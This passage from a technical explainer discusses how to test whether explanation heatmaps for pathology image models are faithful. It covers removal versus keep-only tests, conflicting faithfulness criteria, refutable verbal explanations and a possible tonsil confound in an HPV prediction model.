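With black as the replacement, all the explainers were close to random, and HiResCAM was nominally worse than random. With attention masking, the best explainers beat random by 0.176. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout alternated as the best explainer, but their error margins overlapped throughout. More importantly, an unsuitable replacement can hide almost all of the difference between a good map and a random one.

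The team prefers attention masking because it leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The model was only 57% accurate, so the ranking may differ for a more accurate model. HiResCAM had a middling result here but did well on prostate tissue, which is a reason to repeat such tests for each model.

The ranking also depended on whether an explainer targeted a specific class. When the team averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its result under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. Attention weights are not tied to a class, so comparing them with a class-specific method such as GraphGrad-CAM tests two differences at once.

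### When tests of faithfulness contradict each other

Even with a perfect method of removal, different tests can prefer different maps. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with an example of four features, which we can treat as four nuclei. The full set has a score of 20. Three maps each highlight a different pair:

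| Highlighted pair | Drop when the pair is removed | Drop when only the pair is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 14 | 19 |
| 2 and 3 | 15 | 13 |
| 3 and 4 | 19 | 14 |

Nuclei 3 and 4 rank highest in the removal test, because removing them together causes the largest drop. Nuclei 2 and 3 rank highest in the keep-only test, because keeping them preserves the most. A third test, infidelity, measures how well each importance score predicts the effect of removing that nucleus alone. Those effects are 12, 3, 2 and 1 for nuclei 1 to 4, so a map that ranks nuclei 1 and 2 highest does best. The tests disagree because each nucleus's effect depends on which others are present. Nucleus 1 matters most when the other three are present, but adds little when only nucleus 2 is.

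Redundant nuclei can produce a similar conflict in tissue. If an RoI contains 500 similar tumour nuclei and the map highlights 25, the model may give the same diagnosis whether those 25 are removed or are the only ones kept. The map would then fail the removal test but pass the retention test.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that more than one test can be correct when such conflicts arise, because "faithful" can mean different things and the right meaning depends on how the explanation will be used. The removal test is appropriate if a pathologist will read the red nuclei as those the model could not do without, and the keep-only test is appropriate if the red nuclei are supposed to be enough for the diagnosis. This is a sensible way to choose, provided that researchers decide before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could pick whichever test favours their explainer. *What Does It Mean to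 Remove an Edge?* also cites work in which researchers constructed explanations that scored well but did not explain the model, so even a well-chosen test can give misleading scores.

### Stating an explanation as a claim that experiments can refute

Removing a nucleus takes away its size, shape and staining together, so the test can't show which of them the model used. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, propose stating the explanation in words and trying to refute it. They regard a heatmap as a measurement and reserve the term "explanation" for a description of the model's behaviour that predicts its output on new images.

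They tested a model that predicts risk from colorectal cancer tissue. They used its developers' analyses to write an explanation of the risk score, in which aggressive tumour and invasion of fat raise it, while well-differentiated tissue and organised immune infiltration lower it. They then slid a window across real slides so that one of these features gradually came into view, and tracked the score.

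Two of the three tissue components the team tested gave problematic results. Healthy glands raised the risk score, and the team often saw very high scores for glands elsewhere. Lymphocytes also raised it in one example, although they had low scores in many other places. Fat cells mixed with tumour cells raised the score consistently, as the explanation predicted. The method avoids artificial holes by using only real tissue, but moving the window also pushes some tissue out of view, and the team selected the locations by hand.

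Schirris and colleagues compared explanations by having GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, describe 132 patches and use each explanation to predict whether the risk score would be high or low. The detailed explanation had an AUC of 0.62, no better than a crude rule that tumour cells raise the score and lymphocytes lower it. Reversing the rule gave 0.38, and an irrelevant explanation about cows and camels gave 0.55. On the 29 patches with the most extreme scores, the detailed explanation reached 0.79 and the crude rule 0.77. The method could distinguish sensible explanations from bad ones, but not a detailed explanation from a simple one. Errors by GPT-4o in reading the tissue may have contributed to this result.

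Researchers might claim that a breast subtyping model calls RoIs malignant because their nuclei are large. They could test this by comparing the model's predictions for RoIs with small, dark nuclei and RoIs with large, pale ones. If the model called the first group malignant more often, the claim would be in doubt, even if every map had highlighted tumour nuclei. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to combinations of features by measuring how well a slide model's behaviour fits human-readable decision rules.

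Faithful heatmaps can also suggest claims to test. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues examined a model that predicts human papillomavirus (HPV) infection from head and neck tumours. They counted the cell types in the top 10% of each LRP heatmap and sorted the HPV-positive slides into groups. In one group, the model's evidence included many inflammatory cells outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil, a common site of HPV-related cancer. The model may have learned to recognise the tonsil instead of the infection. Researchers could test this with HPV-negative tumours from the tonsil. If the model consistently gave them low HPV scores, its predictions could not depend only on recognising the tonsil.
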